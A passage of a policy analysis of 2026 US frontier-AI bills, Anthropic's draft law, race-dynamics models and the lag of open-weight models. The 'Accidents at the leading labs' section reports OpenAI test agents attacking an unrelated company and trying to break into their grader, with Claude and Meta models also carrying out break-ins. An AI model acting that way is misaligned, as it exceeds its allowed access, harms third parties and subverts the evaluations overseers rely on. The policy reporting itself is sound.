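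The July bill introduced the size categories. Obernolte and Trahan's June discussion draft had a single category, for frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies that draft would cover. The July bill also places light requirements on smaller firms, but its upper categories apply only to firms that meet both a revenue and a spending threshold. A laboratory with billions in investment and no product would therefore face only the release and incident reports.

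The bill also lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. That protects growing companies from inflation, but the rule should be reversed for compute, because the amount needed for a dangerous model is likely to fall.

### The emergency order

The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The danger must be that one incident kills or badly injures over 50 people, or does property damage above $1 billion. The model must contribute by giving non-public help with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. The power reaches frontier developers of every size, and it works like this:

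1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close.
2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and lasts up to 45 days.
3. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that the evidence supports the order.
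4. After a written finding, the secretary can issue a final order for 90 days, and can renew it only on a new finding.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Apart from constitutional claims, no court can hear a challenge to a provisional order before then.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

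This would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Anthropic attributed the halt to export controls and restored access on 1 July, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The government can therefore already interrupt access to a frontier model, under a law written for another purpose and without the hearing that the FRONTIER Act would guarantee. The bill might not prevent another suspension, since the government could order one on other grounds, such as keeping technology from a rival.

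According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. But Lau and colleagues report that his co-author, Trahan, might advance a reworked version without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to her changes. His July text would stop states from imposing their own new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Trahan's would override only state laws that are less strict, so the federal rules would be a minimum and California could go further.

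### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), covered developers would test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and tell the Commerce Department about major incidents. Evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The developer could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

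The department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other agency could act. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the risk must exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured, so the government couldn't block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few. This is a fair complaint, but the FRONTIER Act and California's law use the same numbers. Anthropic's draft is narrower because its list of dangers leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons, and because the government must persuade a judge before it can stop a model. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary stop the model first and argue the case afterwards. Charlie Bullock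 of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

The draft is also narrower than Anthropic's framework, although a spokesperson said it represents the framework's proposals. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that in June the company wanted governments to be able to block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". By October, "significant" had become "imminent". The framework also listed a fourth danger, AI that speeds up AI development (Quartz, 2026), which isn't among the draft's reported grounds for blocking a model. Perhaps Anthropic was trying to write something Congress would pass. It also had an obvious interest in making the department that had interrupted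 its business in June go through a judge.

Anthropic wrote in the framework that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". The draft bill would override some state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports. These positions are consistent only if the draft bill is a strong federal law, and Bullock's comparison gives some reason to doubt that it is.

### Warner's framework and the Senate talks

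Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wants the government to lead the testing. His July 2026 framework includes a SAFE AI Act, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes technical standards, would lead the testing and verification of models. Crowell & Moring's summary mentions no power to refuse a release, but it does mention a ban on software meant to bypass AI safety controls. Such a ban could hinder safety researchers, who use further training to remove safeguards from open-weight models so they can study the models.

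In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, relays the terms that Senate aides and others described to Reuters. Developers would have a duty of care requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators hadn't settled how much power the government would hold or who would run the tests.

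A developer can pass every listed test and still have ignored a danger that nobody thought to list. A duty of care covers such dangers, but a developer may learn what the duty required only when a court decides, years later, that it fell short.

### Four developers under two sets of rules

The table applies the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's proposals to four imaginary developers whose yearly figures stay constant for three years. It assumes Anthropic's bill keeps the criteria in the company's framework.

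| Developer | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Startup: 10²⁴ FLOP, $30 million revenue, $80 million AI spending | No duties | No duties |
| University: 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, no AI revenue, $100 million AI spending | No duties | No duties, because it has too little money |
| Open-weight developer: 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $300 million revenue, $800 million AI spending | Registers, publishes a safety framework, pays for a yearly audit, reports on releases and incidents | No duties, because it has too little money |
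| Leading lab: 10²⁷ FLOP, $30 billion revenue, $20 billion AI spending | All of the above, plus a licensed verifier that reports at least every six months | Tests its models, publishes safety plans and results, admits evaluators, protects whistleblowers, reports incidents |

The open-weight developer spends $2.4 billion on AI over three years, well over the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold, but it never spends $1 billion in a single year, so Anthropic's criteria exempt it. This exemption supports Amodei's claim that his rules favour smaller competitors. It fits badly with his demand in July for tests of *all* sufficiently capable models, because the developer is exempt for spending too little, however capable its model is.

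The university would face the most requirements in Europe. Its model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so if the university put it on the European market, it would have to evaluate the model and report incidents, as any large company would.

The startup's position would change if it adapted someone else's open-weight frontier model instead of training from scratch. The FRONTIER Act counts the compute of the original run as well as later training, so the adapted model would probably still be a frontier model. It is less clear whether the startup would have "trained" it after contributing perhaps a thousandth of the compute. If it did, a company with ten employees would have to file release and incident reports. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on its developer's duties only after using more than a third of the original compute.

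### Whether a power to block is a licence

Critics such as Sacks see little difference between required tests and a licence. If a developer can't release a model until officials approve it, the approval is a licence for that model, whatever the law calls it. Amodei has encouraged this reading by comparing AI models to aircraft, which have to pass technical inspections before they ship, as The Decoder notes. American regulators approve each new airliner design before it can carry passengers, and requiring every sufficiently capable model to pass tests before release would be much the same.

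Under a licence, a developer can't release a model until the government approves it, and the permit bill from Sanders and Casar works the same way. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would let the developer release its model unless the government produces evidence of an imminent catastrophe. An understaffed department would therefore hold up every release under a licence, but almost none under these two bills.

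Registration under the FRONTIER Act also somewhat resembles a licence, because a large developer couldn't train or operate a frontier model without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a fee. But the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and the bill gives officials no grounds for rejecting a developer that files truthfully and pays. The fine for not registering is $10,000 a day, which is very little for a company that spends billions. Only the verifiers would have to convince the government of their competence before starting work.

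Testing amounts to licensing if every model must pass before release, but not if the government can only intervene at the last minute or afterwards. Even the stricter rule doesn't limit the number of licences, and a developer that fails can improve its model and try again. The weaker power is less of a burden on developers but probably can't be as safe, because a government that has to find a danger before it can act will sometimes find it too late. Supporters of testing often talk as if they could have the safety of the stricter rule without the added burden.

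### When the weights are already public

Finding a danger late may be tolerable if the model is closed. Suppose a model passes its tests, and six months later researchers discover a way to make it design a pathogen. The developer can switch the model off that afternoon, or the secretary can order the developer to do so. Aviation regulators used a similar power in 2019, when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, although they had approved the design.

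Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can shut down every copy. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted together with them. It would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But it would not bind a stranger who had downloaded the weights and was working alone. The developer would have to take down its own copy, while copies held by such strangers would still work.

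The bill makes this worse by letting a developer wait to publish its report on a new model until it releases the model. Officials would then have no guaranteed chance to read about the risks before the weights were public. A very large developer would have a verifier inside the company who might warn officials earlier, but the open-weight developer in the table would have only its yearly audit.

Officials who wanted to act earlier would have to show that the risk was "imminent". Tests before release can show that a model could help an attacker, but usually not that an attack is coming. The FRONTIER Act may still allow earlier action, because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" risk, and a risk can be present long before the harm occurs. A secretary could argue that publishing a dangerous model's weights creates the risk immediately. The developer would answer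 that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless, and a court would have to decide.

Amodei's principle of equal tests for open and closed models is also harder to apply than it sounds. Testers can give a closed model credit for filters on its answers, monitoring of its users and the developer's power to close accounts. Anyone can run an open-weight model without these safeguards and train away its refusals too. A realistic test of an open-weight model would therefore have to examine what a determined person could turn it into. Moonshot's removal of cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro would count in such a test only to the extent that the knowledge was difficult to restore. Testers could therefore judge a closed model safe enough to release and an open-weight model with identical abilities unsafe. That would be a fair judgement of risk, but open-weight developers would still experience it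 as a stricter rule.

Developers could reduce the difficulty by releasing models in stages. A developer could first sell access to a model running on its own computers, monitor misuse for several months, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happened. The FRONTIER Act partly supports this approach by listing the release of weights among the changes that can require a new risk assessment and public report. Amodei also points to research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules, which he thinks may make open weights safer. Staging would slow open-weight developers somewhat, and it couldn't reveal misuse that becomes possible only once people have the weights.

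## Whether more competitors make developers less careful

Testing rules would let any number of companies compete at the frontier, but supporters of a small field think competition itself is dangerous. A developer that spends an extra month checking a model may fall a month behind a rival that doesn't. This incentive to cut safety work is called race pressure. If race pressure grows with the number of rivals, the earlier calculation of the unilateralist's curse understates the risk of a crowded field, because it assumed that every developer had the same fixed chance of making a mistake, however many rivals it had.

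### A race between two teams or five

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. The winner's s is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

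The size of µ, the maximum capability a team can have, determines how much skill counts compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score, which is a small advantage if µ is 4 but a decisive one if µ is 0.5.

"Enmity", written e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A company that would go bankrupt if it came second has high enmity even if it bears its rival no ill will.

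In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team considers cutting its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those its AI is now more dangerous by ε, which costs it ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

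s = µ/(en)

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

With e and µ both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level s of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, s falls to 1/5 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. A team in a larger field is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its AI dangerous, while cutting corners helps it as much as it would in a smaller one. Each of the five teams has a 4% chance of building an AI that works, but would have a 20% chance if they all took full precautions.

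The formula depends on enmity (e) and the number of teams (n) only through their product, so halving either one does the same amount of good. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the model to study one way to make losing less painful, which is for the winner to promise to share extraordinary profits. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman themselves suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams.

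They also worked out what happens when the teams know more. If each knows only its own capability x, it chooses safety of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams gamble and strong ones don't. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team chooses its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to 1. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | e = 1, µ = 1: two teams | Five teams | e = 0.5, µ = 4: two teams | Five teams |
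|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 12% | 27% |

In one case, adding teams makes the race slightly safer. When teams know only their own capability, the most capable team always wins, and it takes risks only if it is weak. The most capable of five teams is less likely to be weak than the most capable of two. At e = 0.5 and µ = 4, this outweighs the extra competitive pressure, and the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

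However, this exception depends on the number of teams and the enmity between them. With the same settings, the risk is lowest, at about 3%, with three or four teams, then rises to 12.5% with seven and 34% with ten. If the enmity is 1 instead of 0.5, the risk is 8% with two teams and 33% with five. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations.

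Nobody has measured e or µ for real AI companies, so none of these percentages is a forecast. But the percentages differ far more between the two halves of the table than between two teams and five. If the model is roughly right, governments might achieve more by making losing less ruinous, or recklessness less useful, than by limiting the number of developers.

### Leaders and laggards

The 2013 model has only one round, so no team can fall behind and respond. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) asked when rival states deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. If the rivals are only moderately adversarial, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. On those assumptions, a weak extra competitor adds little danger. This no longer holds if the rivals are highly adversarial.

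*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human participants in a simplified race developed AI less safely when they fell behind. Playing such a game is very different from running a laboratory, but the result suggests that a developer's caution depends partly on its position in the race, which the number of developers doesn't show.

Five evenly matched companies could therefore be more dangerous than one clear leader with forty companies far behind it. Distillation and stolen weights would increase the pressure on the leader by shortening its lead. This supports Amodei's wish to protect America's lead better than it supports limiting the number of American companies.

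Other authors doubt that racing is rational. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), supporters of racing see the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither raced. The paper argues that these supporters overestimate the prize and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

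These papers are about countries, but the disagreement applies to companies too. In the 2013 model, each team treats its rivals' precautions as fixed. If a company's restraint makes its rivals more willing to show restraint, that assumption is wrong, and slowing down hurts the company less than the model implies.

### What the companies did in 2026

The clearest evidence of race pressure comes from Anthropic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company must add as its models become more capable. The policy used to include a pledge to pause if those safeguards weren't ready, whatever competitors did. The third version, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

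That is close to the model's public-information case, where the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead. Anthropic had presented itself as the careful company since its founding. If competition could make it weaken this promise, less careful companies probably feel the pressure too.

Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training later that year while rivals carried on. OpenAI paused training on its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks before its limited release, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold while it added new safeguards.

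Anthropic delayed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report, says the company also paused the general release of new frontier models and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving over a hundred more, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Smaller research projects continued. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" among American companies that are "rarely more than a few months apart". Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead.

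Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post hostile to Amodei. The post isn't a strong source, but other coverage confirms that Google was releasing leading models that autumn.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* questions how much Anthropic really gave up, since nobody outside the company saw the original November date and Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to resume. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. But it had already disclosed the delay to investors in its October prospectus, as a risk to the business. A false statement there would expose the company to legal action, so even this sceptical author believes that Anthropic postponed something.

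The pauses rule out a crude version of the race argument, in which a company with rivals never stops for safety. They conflict less with the 2013 model. Anthropic had the highest-scoring model on the Artificial Analysis index in November, and a leader with some margin has room to take precautions. OpenAI paused after its own agents had attacked another company, when continuing as before would also have been obviously risky. We can't infer from either case what a company would do if it were falling behind and hadn't had an accident.

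Investors didn't seem to punish Anthropic for the delay. Its shares rose by about 8% in early trading on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay. But index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise isn't good evidence that investors approved.

### Accidents at the leading labs

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents under test attacked Hugging Face, a company unrelated to their task. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says the agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to break into the system that was grading them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents took part. The economic damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

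He also warns against treating the attack as one company's failure. Claude and Meta models had carried out break-ins too, so by the autumn at least three of the four leading American developers had had an accident of this kind.

These accidents weaken the case for trusting a few companies. They also show a risk that the 2013 model leaves out. In that model, only the winner can cause harm, and only once it has built its AI, but OpenAI's agents did their damage during an evaluation. If any developer can cause an accident at any stage, each additional developer adds some risk even if it has no chance of winning, as in the unilateralist's curse.

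A supporter of licensing might therefore ask how many accidents fifty such companies would have had. The number is hard to estimate, because most smaller developers have less capable agents, which would be less able to break into anything, and an accident at an obscure company might never become public. No one has shown that competition caused the accidents, either. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, considers both uncontrollable technology and ordinary industry-wide negligence as explanations. Having fewer rivals might help if hurry caused the negligence, but a single unhurried laboratory could have made the same mistake if the problem was that developers didn't understand their agents well enough.

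### Whether a few companies can agree to slow down

Developers in a small field may also find it easier to agree on a slower pace. Suppose an agreement fails if anyone breaks it, and each developer has a 90% chance of keeping its word, independently of the others. The agreement would then hold 59% of the time with five developers and about 0.5% of the time with fifty. Five developers are also easier to monitor than fifty. In practice their decisions wouldn't be independent, because companies watch each other before deciding, but this probably also favours a small group whose members can see what the others are doing.

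Many people inside the companies want to be able to slow down. Their letter of 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier", says that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Besides Amodei, the signatories included Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

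The letter asks for the tools to slow down if that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), so a person could sign it and still oppose slowing down that year. The signatories also acknowledge that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

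Amodei turned the idea into a plan on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had come to believe that AI was improving much faster because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He argued that they could learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

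His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training and safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
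3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

The first step supports the others, because a company that can't check whether its rivals have slowed down has a strong reason not to slow down itself.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and said the next day that companies needn't wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that the pace should slow. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported the evaluators but insisted that a "handful of entities" must not control AI.

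Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model from customers would reduce misuse, but it is a much smaller concession than it looks because the company could still use the model to build the next one, which is the acceleration Amodei was most worried about. A public agreement to withhold models could even hide a continuing race inside the companies.

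Unlike the others, Mark Zuckerberg implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He may have been right about Meta's delay, but a company that decides for itself when to wait can also decide to stop waiting when a rival gets ahead, which was the problem with Anthropic's policy.

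Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei about the race to the bottom but objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. An agreement that slowed every company equally would preserve their current ranking, which would appeal to the leader but not to companies further back. Even a safety agreement made in good faith could therefore fail because companies disagreed about its terms.

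By the end of November the companies had made the most progress on the first step. Anthropic agreed in October to an assessment by METR, which published findings in November. Six companies also endorsed outside checks in the voluntary White House accord of 29 September. But Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that laboratories aren't giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A rival deciding whether to slow down would need to know how much the evaluators can see.

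For the second step, there were separate pauses but no common limit on pace. Amodei asked Congress for one on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for a law. Developers would assess the risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. They would have to undergo tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. They would wait before using a much stronger model to improve its successor. Officials could stop training or deployment if a developer's safeguards were too weak for its model's capabilities.

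Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is trying a voluntary one of 14 days, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security research. The gap fits the race argument, because a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals every day, while a law would make its American rivals wait too. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what counts as safety research. An embedded evaluator could check those decisions, but even an honest one would find it hard to classify the many experiments that improve both a model's safety and its usefulness.

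Greg Casar, the co-sponsor of the superintelligence ban, thought Amodei's proposals were too weak. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," he wrote, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

The third step is the hardest. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, and China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American hegemony. The two governments have since agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but doesn't slow development. A cartel of five American laboratories might be easy to supervise, but it would still face competition from Chinese developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek.

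*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain between two countries that might hold without an outside enforcer. The lagging country gives up one dangerous kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. When the rewards of being first are high, this prevents a race only if the gap between the countries is neither too small nor too large. Amodei wants American export controls to stay in place during any talks, so he would be asking China to hold back while offering it less than this bargain does.

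### When rivals make each other safer

Amodei also thinks that competition can make companies more careful. He calls this the "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect among customers and in the press.

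Competition can lead developers to match each other's safety commitments, and there is at least one public example. Altman matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators on the day Amodei announced it, before any law required it.

Mowshowitz accepts that the hiring effect exists but suspects that some applicants praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give rivals a false idea of how important the practice is. His main objection is that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, so it encourages others to go faster as well as to be safer. Amodei admits this tension, writing that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

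Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman left this effect out, since precautions in their model only lower a team's score. Suppose that better recruits and more customers make up for half the points a team loses by taking each precaution (the half is an invented figure). Cutting corners then helps only half as much, and when no team knows any team's capability, even its own, the level of safety doubles. With e and µ at 1, the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 60% for five teams and from 50% to zero for two.

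So the effect helps most when few teams are competing, but it requires at least two, because a single national project would leave researchers and customers with nowhere else to go. It also works only for precautions that outsiders can see, such as published safety policies, which job applicants can compare. Applicants can't tell which company cut an internal test short.

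## Whether the strongest capabilities can be kept with a few

Even if a small group of developers agrees to slow down or work under licences, outsiders may still build the same thing. The leaders could stay ahead for decades while everything they make reaches other people within a year, because by then they would have something better. That lead might satisfy someone who mainly worries about a rival army having a stronger model, but it does much less for someone who fears the first model able to help start a pandemic, because everybody would still have a model that capable within a year.

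### What spreads a capability and what holds it back

Training methods keep improving, so a fixed level of capability takes less compute each year. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012, which is a fall by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their plausible range was five to fourteen months, or a factor of 5.3 to 1.8 a year. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the factor was by then about 4. But Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that most of the gain came from methods that help large training runs much more than small ones, so a developer with little compute benefits less than the average suggests.

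Comparing two models gives a rough check on the 2024 estimate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which scored 126 on Epoch's capability index in March 2023. DeepSeek's V3 scored 133 in December 2024 with about a sixth of the training compute. This implies that the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of at least 2.8 a year, in line with the 2024 estimate.

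Followers can also copy a leading model's skills imperfectly through ordinary access to it, a method called distillation, or steal its weights and get all of its skills. The smaller form of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes, and a thief could copy a closed model of that size in about three hours over a connection of one gigabit a second. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to ten megabits a second, the copying would take thirteen days, which might give someone time to notice it.

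Rising costs favour the leaders. Matching last year's model gets cheaper, but each new frontier model tends to need more compute than the one before, and advanced chips are scarce. Secrecy also helps, since closed developers publish few of their methods. Customers can't distill a model if its developer never sells access to it, but the developer then gives up the revenue. A law that let only five companies train frontier models, but allowed them to sell access to anyone, would not prevent others from distilling those models.

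### How long a lead lasts

Suppose a leader spends k times as much on a model as a follower can afford, and the cost of matching that model falls by a factor of f each year. The follower can afford to match it after

t = ln k / ln f

years. If the leader spends $1 billion and the follower has $100 million, k is 10. With f at 3, the cost of matching falls to $333 million after one year and $111 million after two, and it reaches the follower's budget after about 25 months.

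| Leader's spending compared with the follower's | Cost halves each year | Falls to a third | Falls to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 10 times | 40 months | 25 months | 12 months |
| 100 times | 80 months | 50 months | 24 months |

The follower's budget usually grows as well. If it doubled every year, the 25 months in the example would shrink to about 15.

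Real followers have sometimes been much faster than this. By Epoch's figures, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) scored within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) with about an eleventh of the compute. To close an elevenfold gap in under six months through falling costs alone, costs would have to fall more than a hundredfold a year, far outside the 2024 range. Part of the explanation may be Epoch's compute figure for GPT-5, which Epoch itself labels speculative. Moonshot may also have tuned its model to the benchmarks, distilled stronger models, or saved money by knowing which approaches had worked for others. The formula is therefore better for showing what extends a lead than for predicting how long a lead will last.

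### The lag in practice

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the closed leader by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it measured the time back to the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average rises to six months if the open model's estimated score has to be strictly higher than the closed one's. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Epoch thinks its method may understate the gap because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed labs sometimes withhold their most capable models.

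The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks that test single skills and almost seven months behind on a simulated attack against a company network. AISI treats the simulated attack as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

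Other estimates are longer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in general capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on its cyber index, was six to seven months behind. At the low end, Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days. A planner could reasonably assume a lag of three to eight months for most skills. But AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will soon repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

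### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed at first to have closed the gap. The company launched the model on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters and could take in a million tokens at once, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 until early 2027, Fortune (2026) reported. Within days Moonshot had to stop registering new users because it ran short of computing power.

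K3 scored 57 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index then in use, third behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Counterpoint Research (2026) noted that it came first in Arena's ranking for building web pages, with 1,679 to Fable 5's 1,631. K3 beat Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot had chosen to publish, but beat Fable 5 on only 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the blogger scaling01 (2026). K3 cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and outranked it for general text. Axios (2026) gave the strongest interpretation in its headline, *China just erased America's AI lead*.

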